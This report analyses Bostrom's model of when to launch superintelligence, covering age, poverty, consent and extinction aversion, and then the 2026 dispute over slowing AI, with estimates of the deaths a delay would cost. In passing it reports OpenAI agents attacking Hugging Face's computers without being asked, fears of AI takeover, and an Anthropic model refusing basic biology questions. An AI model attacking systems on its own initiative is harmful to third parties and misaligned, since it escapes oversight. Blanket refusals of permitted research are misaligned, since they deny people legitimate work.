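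How much the risk of a permanent pause should worry living people depends on how much they stand to gain from pausing. In the 20% example, with no discounting and no change in quality of life, the best delay is eight months and adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the pause would become permanent and leave everyone with 40 years would make it better for them to launch at once. With the more realistic mortality rate of 0.8% during the wait, the best delay is about 11 years and adds about 92 years to life expectancy. The pause would then be worthwhile if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 8%.

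## Old and young, consent and descendants: the dispute over Bostrom's model

The timing formula in Bostrom's 2026 paper is based on an average person with 40 years left to live. A launch date that suits this person may be far too late for someone old and far too early for someone young.

### Rosa and Leo

Suppose Rosa is 84 and can expect another 10 years of life, while her grandson Leo is 20 and can expect another 60. The catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, one of the many combinations in Bostrom's tables, and a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 more years. With no discounting and no change in quality of life, a person should want to launch once the risk has fallen to

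p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is 0.105. Rosa's death rate is 10% a year, so her threshold is 48% and she should want an immediate launch. Leo's rate is 1.7% and his threshold is 13%, so he should want to wait four years. That wait would raise his life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,142 and cut hers from 1,120 to 819.

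A constant death rate overstates Leo's risk of dying, because few people die in their twenties. The last two columns of the table use a death rate that is 0.065% at age 20, in line with Bostrom's figure for healthy young adults, and doubles every ten years after that.

| Age | Years left without AI | Best delay, constant death rate | Best delay, rising death rate | Risk at launch, rising death rate |
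|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 4 years | 22 years | 2% |
| 40 | 41 | 11 months | 13 years | 5% |
| 60 | 25 | none | 5 years | 12% |
| 84 | 10 | none | none | 20% |

By Leo's preferred date, Rosa would be 106 if she were still alive. The median person in the world is a little over 30, and a 30-year-old should want to wait about 17 years. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the wait falls to about five years.

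Who controls the launch can therefore matter as much as any value in the formula. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry. If Leo's generation waited 22 years and then let a new group of 20-year-olds decide, the new group would want to wait another 11 years.

Leo also has more time to benefit from ordinary medicine. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Leo's break-even risk for launching now rather than never would be 96% if he had no hope of a longer life without AI, but 67% if he thought there was a 30% chance of getting the same 1,400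 years anyway. Rosa's would stay at 99%, because she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit from such medicine.

### Rich and poor

Bostrom expects people who are poor or miserable to favour an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In his model, this depends on discounting. Take two people with 40 years left who face an initial risk of 50%. Success would make life 1.2 times as good for one, who is already comfortable, and five times as good for the other, who is poor. Without discounting, both should want to wait about nine years, because 1,400 years of life is so much to gain that the quality of those years hardly affects the timing. With a 3% discount rate, the comfortable person should still wait nine and a half years, but the poor person should wait less than five.

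This assumes that poor people would share in the benefits and that the worst outcome is death. A LessWrong commenter thinks it is more likely that a few powerful people would get an AI that obeyed them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. If failure meant living for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as those after success would be good, the break-even risk in Bostrom's first model would fall from 97% to 49%. Poor people would probably have the most to fear from such a failure, so their poverty is not a clear reason for them to want speed.

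### Giving priority to the worse off

Many economists and philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have more to gain from the gamble and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds.

Giving some people's years more weight can greatly shorten the best delay. Suppose a country has ten people like Leo for every one like Rosa, with death rates that rise with age. If everyone's expected years count equally, the best delay is about 14.5 years. It falls to eight years if the years of people like Rosa count double, and to five if they count triple.

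Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it, so their people still have less time to wait on average.

It is less obvious that Rosa is worse off than Leo. She has fewer years left, but she has already lived 64 more than he has. Bostrom doesn't think the years someone has already lived should count against them. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less so far.

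He prefers to compare total lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries these are shortest for people now aged about 80, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour the old, and so favour speed. But this depends entirely on the forecast of medical progress. At today's death rates, Rosa can expect to reach 94 and Leo only 80, because she has already survived dangers that he still faces. Giving priority to the shorter life would then favour Leo and lengthen the delay. If medicine improves enough for Leo to expect a longer life than Rosa, he also has less need of superintelligence.

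### When a life is long enough

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond 70 adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which holds that people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan should get priority for treatment. The two would differ if people normally lived to 500, because a fair innings would then be 500 years but, on the full cup view, living far beyond 70 would still add little.

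On the full cup view, success is worth much less, and Rosa has little to gain or lose. Leo still has 50 years to fill. With death rates that rise with age, he can expect to live about 46.5 of them without AI and 49.1 after a successful launch. If only those years count and their quality stays the same, his break-even risk is 5% instead of 96%. If AI would make them twice as good, his break-even risk is 53%. The view also makes Leo the worse off of the two, so prioritarians would side with him and wait longer.

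Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses being old with being ill, lonely and in pain. If AI restored people's health and their friends were still alive, it is hard to see why life should lose its value at 70. That seems right, but someone who discounts their own future at 3% a year already comes close to the full cup view. For a 20-year-old with 1,400 years ahead, the years after 70 would make up only about a fifth of the total discounted value.

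### What people want besides a long life

Haggstrom's main objection is that the paper counts only the welfare of people alive today, although many of them, himself included, care what happens to future generations. LessWrong commenters similarly argued that people want the world not to end and want to live in one they understand. Some people are deeply suspicious of any attempt to escape death and might be repelled by the changes Bostrom looks forward to.

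Rosa might accept a later launch for Leo's sake, and Leo might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks such effects roughly cancel out, but for Rosa and Leo they don't. With a four-year wait, Rosa loses about 300 expected years and Leo gains about 20, so if each valued the other's years as much as their own, both would want to launch immediately. Concern for living relatives can therefore strengthen the case for speed, while concern for grandchildren who don't exist yet, which the paper leaves out, favors waiting.

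In the comments, Bostrom agreed that people have wishes his calculation doesn't capture. He thought AI could help people understand the world, since most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He said the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, an analysis he had postponed. Haggstrom sees the postponement as a way to deny responsibility, because readers will take the paper as an argument for speed and Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

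Some LessWrong critics also thought that Bostrom underplayed this assumption. He replied that he had put it in the title, which refers to "existing people". The abstract states it too, so the complaint is partly unfair. But existing people can care about future ones, so the title doesn't make the assumption fully clear, and the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Bostrom doesn't endorse that view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share control of a decision. He therefore thinks it is worth working out what the view implies for the decision.

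One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a small chance of immortality. That is true if there is no discounting and every year counts equally. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years, more than the 40 years people have left, so they should accept a 95% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's own adjustments rule out that bet. The chance of success would have to be at least 7% with his medium risk aversion over years of life, or at least 56% with a 3% discount rate instead. Even so, a view that allows any generation to risk ending humanity for a good enough chance of longer lives leaves out something most people care about.

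Bostrom also argued that governments normally take an even narrower view than his, since voters care little about people in other countries. His critic cited climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for centuries as counterexamples. Bostrom answered that countries spend far more on their present citizens than on such projects, and often leave their descendants with large debts. That shows that governments give future people less weight, but not that they would be indifferent to whether future people exist at all, as the model assumes.

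### The case for putting living people first

Matthew Barnett, who argues on LessWrong for faster AI development, thinks policy should usually favour the billions of people who are alive today or will soon exist. He says that if more than 10^23 people could exist in the future, giving each of them significant weight makes the interests of everyone now alive negligible. He rejects any moral theory with that consequence, and would even if he thought AI was more dangerous. He also admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so he is not defending acceleration at a risk of 50% or 97%.

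Barnett doubts that ordinary people care much about humanity's distant future, because they are having fewer children, their financial choices favour the near term, and emissions keep rising despite decades of debate about the climate. This is reasonable evidence that people put themselves and their families first, but weaker evidence of how much they care about extinction. Someone can choose to have few or no children and still be horrified by the thought that nobody will be born again.

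His objection to enormous numbers is fair, but accepting it doesn't mean ignoring extinction. A person could treat the end of humanity as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, however large the future population might be. Living people would still matter a great deal under that weighting, but the acceptable risk could be much lower.

### Consent

In the surgery analogy, the patient agrees to the operation. Haggstrom thinks a launch would need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

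A LessWrong commenter also complained that the analysis leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that patients need to understand the options before they choose, and that an analysis can inform a decision no matter who has the right to make it. He expects the decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which choice to push for. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

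A majority's answer would also depend on the question. Suppose people vote only to maximise their own life expectancy, launching carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and death rates rise with age. Everyone would vote to launch now rather than never, but almost everyone under 60 would vote to wait ten years rather than launch now. A company that asked only whether to launch now or never could claim consent for a launch that most people would rather postpone. Rosa would lose a vote on waiting ten years, and might fairly complain that the majority had sacrificed her life for its own safety.

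Barnett makes a similar complaint about pauses. If a government stops companies from developing a cure and he dies of cancer, he considers himself harmed, just as if someone had held a gun to his surgeon's head. Another commenter answered that failing to prevent a death is different from causing one, and that most people would blame the disease. The gun example is a good reply, because a ban uses force and doesn't merely withhold help. But the surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation, while a launch would risk the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it. Both a launch and an enforced pause therefore need to be justified to the people who might die as a result. A launch needs more justification because it would expose people to a new danger, including many who would have been content to wait.

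### Is it worse if everyone dies together?

In Bostrom's first model, as in Jones's growth models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. A LessWrong commenter attacked the model on this point by imagining an AI that would kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that abhorrent, yet the model narrowly favours it. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse still, because the surviving 3% in the commenter's example could rebuild.

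Bostrom answered that the first model covers only life expectancy and that his later ones include more of what matters. The commenter replied that even in the later models, the best time to launch can be when the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date comes when it is still 32%, which would be equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

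Bostrom also replied that actively killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected consequences are the same. That could excuse a government that declined to ban AI, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that launches a system knowing it has a 32% chance of killing everyone. He argued further that a lottery in which some people die and others live for centuries has very unequal results, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. When everyone dies together, nobody is left to mourn and nobody benefits from anyone else's death. This matters, but few people would think it makes extinction the better outcome.

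Someone who thinks extinction is worse can treat it as k times as bad as the separate loss of every living person's remaining life. If V0 is the value of living people's lives without AI and V1 their value if AI succeeds, the break-even risk becomes

(V1 − V0)/(V1 + (k − 1) × V0).

| How bad extinction is, compared with separate deaths (k) | Break-even risk if AI doubles the value of life | Break-even risk if AI makes it 35 times as valuable |
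|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 77% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The last column uses Bostrom's 1,400 years in place of 40 and counts every year equally. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth only 1.8 times as much as the 40, so the middle column is closer for someone who discounts at that rate. If that person thinks extinction is ten times as bad as separate deaths, they should accept a risk of about 7%, compared with 44% if they thought the two equally bad. A moderate aversion to extinction can therefore overturn the case for a large gamble, even without counting trillions of future people.

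### How much risk people would accept

Haggstrom suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that most would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and would think the question mad. He cites no survey, but if he is right, ordinary people's values are very different from those in the model. Someone with 40 years left who believes the offer but refuses a 1% risk must think that the extra centuries would add almost nothing to their life, or that extinction is more than 2,000 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. But people may refuse because they doubt that anyone can deliver the extra centuries, in which case we can infer little about their values.

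Other evidence, however, suggests a low k for many people, at least before they have thought about what extinction would prevent. Barnett quotes a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" do not consider human extinction uniquely bad. But people's judgment of how bad extinction is doesn't show how much risk of it they would run to live longer.

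A hospital study that Bostrom cites comes closer to measuring a trade. Researchers asked patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

Bostrom uses the study against the full cup view, since these patients clearly valued life well past 70. But it also weakens his claim that the old and sick have less to lose. If 11 months in excellent health are worth no more to these patients than 12 months in their current health, excellent health makes life at most 1.09 times as good. They should then refuse a treatment that offers better health but no extra time if it has more than about an 8% chance of killing them at once. Rosa's reason to hurry would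 then have to come almost entirely from the prospect of a much longer life.

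## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI and the deaths a delay would cost

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down, and critics replied that patients would die as a result. Participants in the dispute mostly disagreed about how dangerous AI is, what China would do, and how soon AI could cure diseases. Few disagreed about how much living people matter.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

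Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. The second is that a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

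In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Bostrom gives much the same reason for pausing late, once researchers have the real system to study.

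In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators within each company. The laws would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

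Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes a 14-day version of the waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says that "stopping or pausing" AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he means a halt. The six-week delay is a pause if the word covers any deliberate delay.

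Amodei has a large financial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay. Limits on every company's speed could help the leader keep its lead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, neither of whom was in the lead, also responded favourably. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on news of the November measures, so investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much. Karpf mainly worries about letting the industry police itself, which is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, not a reason to go faster.

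### Patients on both sides

Mika Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical records, thinks both Amodei's side and its opponents have ignored the sick. In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and argues that a slowdown would preserve the status quo. In *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching*, Stinson (2026) also warns that slowing AI in healthcare could harm patients.

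Newton's evidence comes from tools that hospitals already use. Researchers at Johns Hopkins ran an AI warning system for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, on 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among the patients it flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, though some of that difference may reflect which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly. The evidence on breast cancer is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial, in which Swedish researchers assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. AI screening detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms. But the trial measured detection, and finding a cancer early doesn't always prevent a death.

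Neither tool resembles the systems Amodei wants to slow down, as Newton stresses. He asks supporters of a slowdown to say whether they mean only the most advanced models, and to write an exemption for medicine. Amodei's proposed law is about the most advanced models, so the two could agree on quite a lot. Newton also complains, correctly, that the case for a slowdown has no evidence comparable to a randomised trial, but the risk of human extinction can't be tested that way.

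Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, had made a much harsher accusation in his 2023 Techno-Optimist Manifesto. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called allowing them "a form of murder". This is partly a claim about values, because he equates keeping a cure from existing with killing. Barnett's example of the gun held to his surgeon's head also raises the question of whether the two are equivalent. But Andreessen also assumes that the AI would have worked, arrived in time, and not killed more people than it saved.

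Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, hopes AI will be delayed, even though she would benefit more than most people from a cure for cancer. At 20, she learned that she carried a mutation with a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. She was 35 at the time of writing, and her risk of breast cancer would be one in four by 40. Amodei had been her mentor when he worked on detecting cancer.

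Pierson and Amodei disagree at least partly about how soon AI will cure diseases, though the title suggests that they differ in how much they value survival. Pierson says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. But she isn't confident enough that AI will cure cancer soon to bet her life on it, and she thinks its other effects are arriving too fast for institutions to handle. Someone who shared her values but accepted Amodei's medical forecast might well want AI to develop faster than she does.

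### Risk, China and feasibility

Some of Amodei's critics think he is waiting far too long to slow down. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied the main figures for Gan's 18-month example. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

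The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also disagrees with Amodei about risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice will make AI safe. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He doesn't dispute that a cure for cancer would be wonderful, but he doesn't think Anthropic is careful enough to be trusted with the attempt.

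People can also disagree about whether a pause lowers the risk at all. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) contrasts US Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an immediate halt and a ban on superintelligence, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asks what people would do with the time. Patel thinks a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. If he is right, even someone who gives enormous weight to future generations should oppose the halt.

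People with otherwise similar fears about AI disagree about how to deal with China. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* notes that China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", which is a bad sign for such talks. This disagreement is about what governments will do, so Lifland and Amodei could have it even if they placed the same value on a year of life.

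### What a year of delay costs

The highest plausible estimate of the deaths a delay would cause assumes that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive, or roughly 0.75%, would then die during a one-year delay. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, because a 0.75% chance of everyone dying also amounts to 62 million expected deaths.

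The required cut is smaller when the risk is high, because some of those who die while waiting would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's delay has to lower it by 0.68 percentage points, to 9.32%. If it starts at 50%, a cut of 0.38 points is enough.

AI may do much less than this. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths, and the required cut would be 0.075 points. Even this is too high, because it gives every death the same weight, however many years of life are lost. Most people saved from one disease would be old and would die of something else a few years later. The last column of the table assumes that each of them would gain 15 years, while everyone alive would lose an average of 40 years to extinction.

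| What AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Required cut in extinction risk, counting deaths | Required cut, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |
| All deaths from cancer | 10 million | 0.12 points | 0.05 points |
| A tenth of all deaths | 6.2 million | 0.075 points | 0.03 points |

The two ways of counting agree in the first row because everyone who survived would gain an equally long life. In the last row, a year's delay is worthwhile for living people if it removes about a 1-in-3,600 chance of extinction. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay therefore varies about 27-fold depending on what AI would do for medicine, even without discounting or counting future people.

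These figures make Amodei's "extra year or two" easy to defend if the risk is substantial. If AI would end all deaths, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need to believe that two years of research could lower it to about 8.6%. Someone who puts it at 1% should oppose the delay if only living people count, because a 1% risk can't fall by 1.5 points. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, even that person should accept the delay if it would cut the risk to 0.85%.

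According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project propose a much longer delay, holding back superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end all deaths, about 7% of people now alive, or roughly 600 million, would die during the ten extra years at today's death rate. But Gan cites figures from the project that put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% without strict regulation and 40% with it. If losing control would kill everyone, people now alive would have a 25% chance of a long life with an immediate launch and about 56% with the delay.

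The project's members could therefore want a long delay based on their own forecasts, even if they didn't care about future generations. Someone with the same values who thought the risk was 5% would oppose a long delay, because even eliminating that risk would not make up for losing 7% of people.

### How far AI speeds up medicine

The drug rentosertib is an example of how long it can take to develop a treatment. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug, which is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. The company said in 2021 that identifying the target and designing the molecule had taken less than 18 months. In September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company can apply for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, testing will have taken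 about nine years, and finding the drug instantly would have made it available less than 18 months sooner.

One drug is not enough to establish the average, and the success rate of trials matters as well as their speed. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so an AI that was better at choosing them could double the number of successful treatments without shortening any trial. It might also help doctors recruit patients or find early signs that a drug is working. But some effects take years to appear in the human body, however capable the researchers are.

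Pierson thinks this is why progress in maths and coding is a poor guide to progress against cancer. An AI can practise coding without limit and find out immediately whether each program works. Data about cancer are limited, and they come from biological experiments and trials that can go no faster than cells grow and patients respond. She also thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of existing AI. AlphaFold predicts protein structures very accurately, but it hasn't yet transformed drug development.

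Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, goes further, arguing in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that medicine isn't short of intelligence. Her institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so she too has a position to defend. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. She says there are already more scientists than laboratories can support.

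This is a good reason to doubt that more papers will produce more cures. It is weaker evidence about what an AI much better than any human scientist could do, since most of those papers presumably contain no great insight. Javorsky also contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on advanced AI in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. But if investors stopped paying for data centres, they seem unlikely to give the money to cancer research instead.

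Javorsky is enthusiastic about specialised AI that predicts whether a drug will be toxic or helps surgeons find the edge of a tumour. Small companies and universities build most of these tools. A pause that applied only to the largest general models would not restrict that work, so an estimate of the deaths caused by the pause should count only the additional deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented.

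Rushing AI development can also delay medical research. Pierson recounts that Anthropic at first made its Fable 5 model refuse most basic questions about biology, because it feared someone might use the model to make biological weapons. This made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A few days later, the American government banned foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. A company that took longer to build precise safeguards might have released the model later and still helped cancer researchers sooner.

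### Why long trials don't make delay free

Even if treatments take nine years to test, a one-year delay to AI would still lead to extra deaths. Suppose AI discovers a treatment that ends all deaths, and patients receive it nine years later. Of every 1,000 people alive at the discovery, about 934 would live long enough to get it. If the discovery came a year later, so would the treatment, and only about 927 of those same people would live long enough. Because of the testing period, the extra deaths would happen in the tenth year instead of the first.

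The required cut in extinction risk doesn't change either. Sixty-six of the 1,000 people would miss the treatment with or without the delay. Among the other 934, about 0.75% would die because of the delay, and an extra 0.75% chance of extinction would kill the same share on average.

Discounting at a pure time preference of 3%, with no change in the quality of life, lowers the required cut in catastrophe risk from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.6. People care less about a treatment nine years away, and the catastrophe would also take the nine ordinary years of life before that treatment.

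A delay could cause far fewer deaths if there is already a queue of drugs waiting to be tested. Suppose laboratories and hospitals can test only a limited number of drugs each year and already have enough promising ones for the next decade. Delaying AI's additions to that queue by a year would barely change what patients receive in that decade, unless the AI's drugs were so good that they were tested first. Javorsky's claim about crowded laboratories supports this possibility. The real situation is probably somewhere between a fixed trial period and a full queue, and it will differ between diseases.

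Faster trials could also make up for a pause. If governments could safely cut testing from nine years to six, treatments would arrive as early after a three-year pause as they would have without either change. ShiZhen AI reports in *Dario Amodei Warns AI Is Outpacing Policy Response* that Amodei called for quicker scientific approval and mandatory safety testing of AI in a June 2026 essay. Shorter trials may miss harmful side effects, but a bad drug doesn't threaten everyone at once. People who oppose a pause because of the patients it would kill should be at least as keen to reform drug approval.

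### A six-week pause and a delay of two or three days

So far, this report has assumed that a one-year pause delays everything AI brings by one year. Anthropic's own pause shows that the delay can be much shorter than the pause. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that putting off pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

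The pause has so little effect because Anthropic delays one training run but continues its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving their methods during the six weeks. The delayed run can then use the improved methods, which makes up most of the lost time.

If AI would end all deaths, a pause that delayed every benefit by six weeks would lead to about 7 million more deaths. A delay of two to three days would lead to 340,000 to 510,000, and the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the pause would fall from about 0.09 percentage points to about 0.005. But Lifland's figure is for dangerous capabilities, not cures. When a cure arrives also depends on who can use the model, what they use it for and how long the trials take. The delay to cures could be longer than three days if medical researchers were waiting for that particular model, or close to zero if they already had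 plenty of drugs to test.

A critic who counts six weeks of deaths against Anthropic is therefore probably exaggerating the cost, but a supporter who counts six weeks of extra safety has made the same mistake. If dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, safety researchers have only three more days to prepare for them. (They may get more out of those weeks if the company also moves staff or computers to safety work, as in Gan's example.)

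Other measures cause a delay longer than their stated length, because each model helps to build the next and the waits add up. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies each time it builds a new frontier model. Lifland estimates that observing it throughout the rapid phase of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day period that Amodei wants in law, those delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. If the benefits of AI came 3.5 to 5 months later and would have ended all deaths, 18 to 26 million more people would die, and the law would need to cut the risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to offset those deaths.

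A formal pause could cause a far longer delay if funding for AI stopped. This is what wolajacy expects, and wolajacy thinks that only gradual improvements in computer chips would then drive AI forward. Katja Grace (2026) disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares someone who fears that a halt would never end to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so useful.

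Grace also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. That is easy to defend if future generations count. If only living people count, it depends on how likely a pause is to last longer than planned. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting another 20 years, and AI would end all deaths. About 14% of people alive today would die in those 20 years, so the 10% chance adds about 1.4 percentage points to the cut in risk needed to justify the pause, nearly twice as much as the planned year adds.
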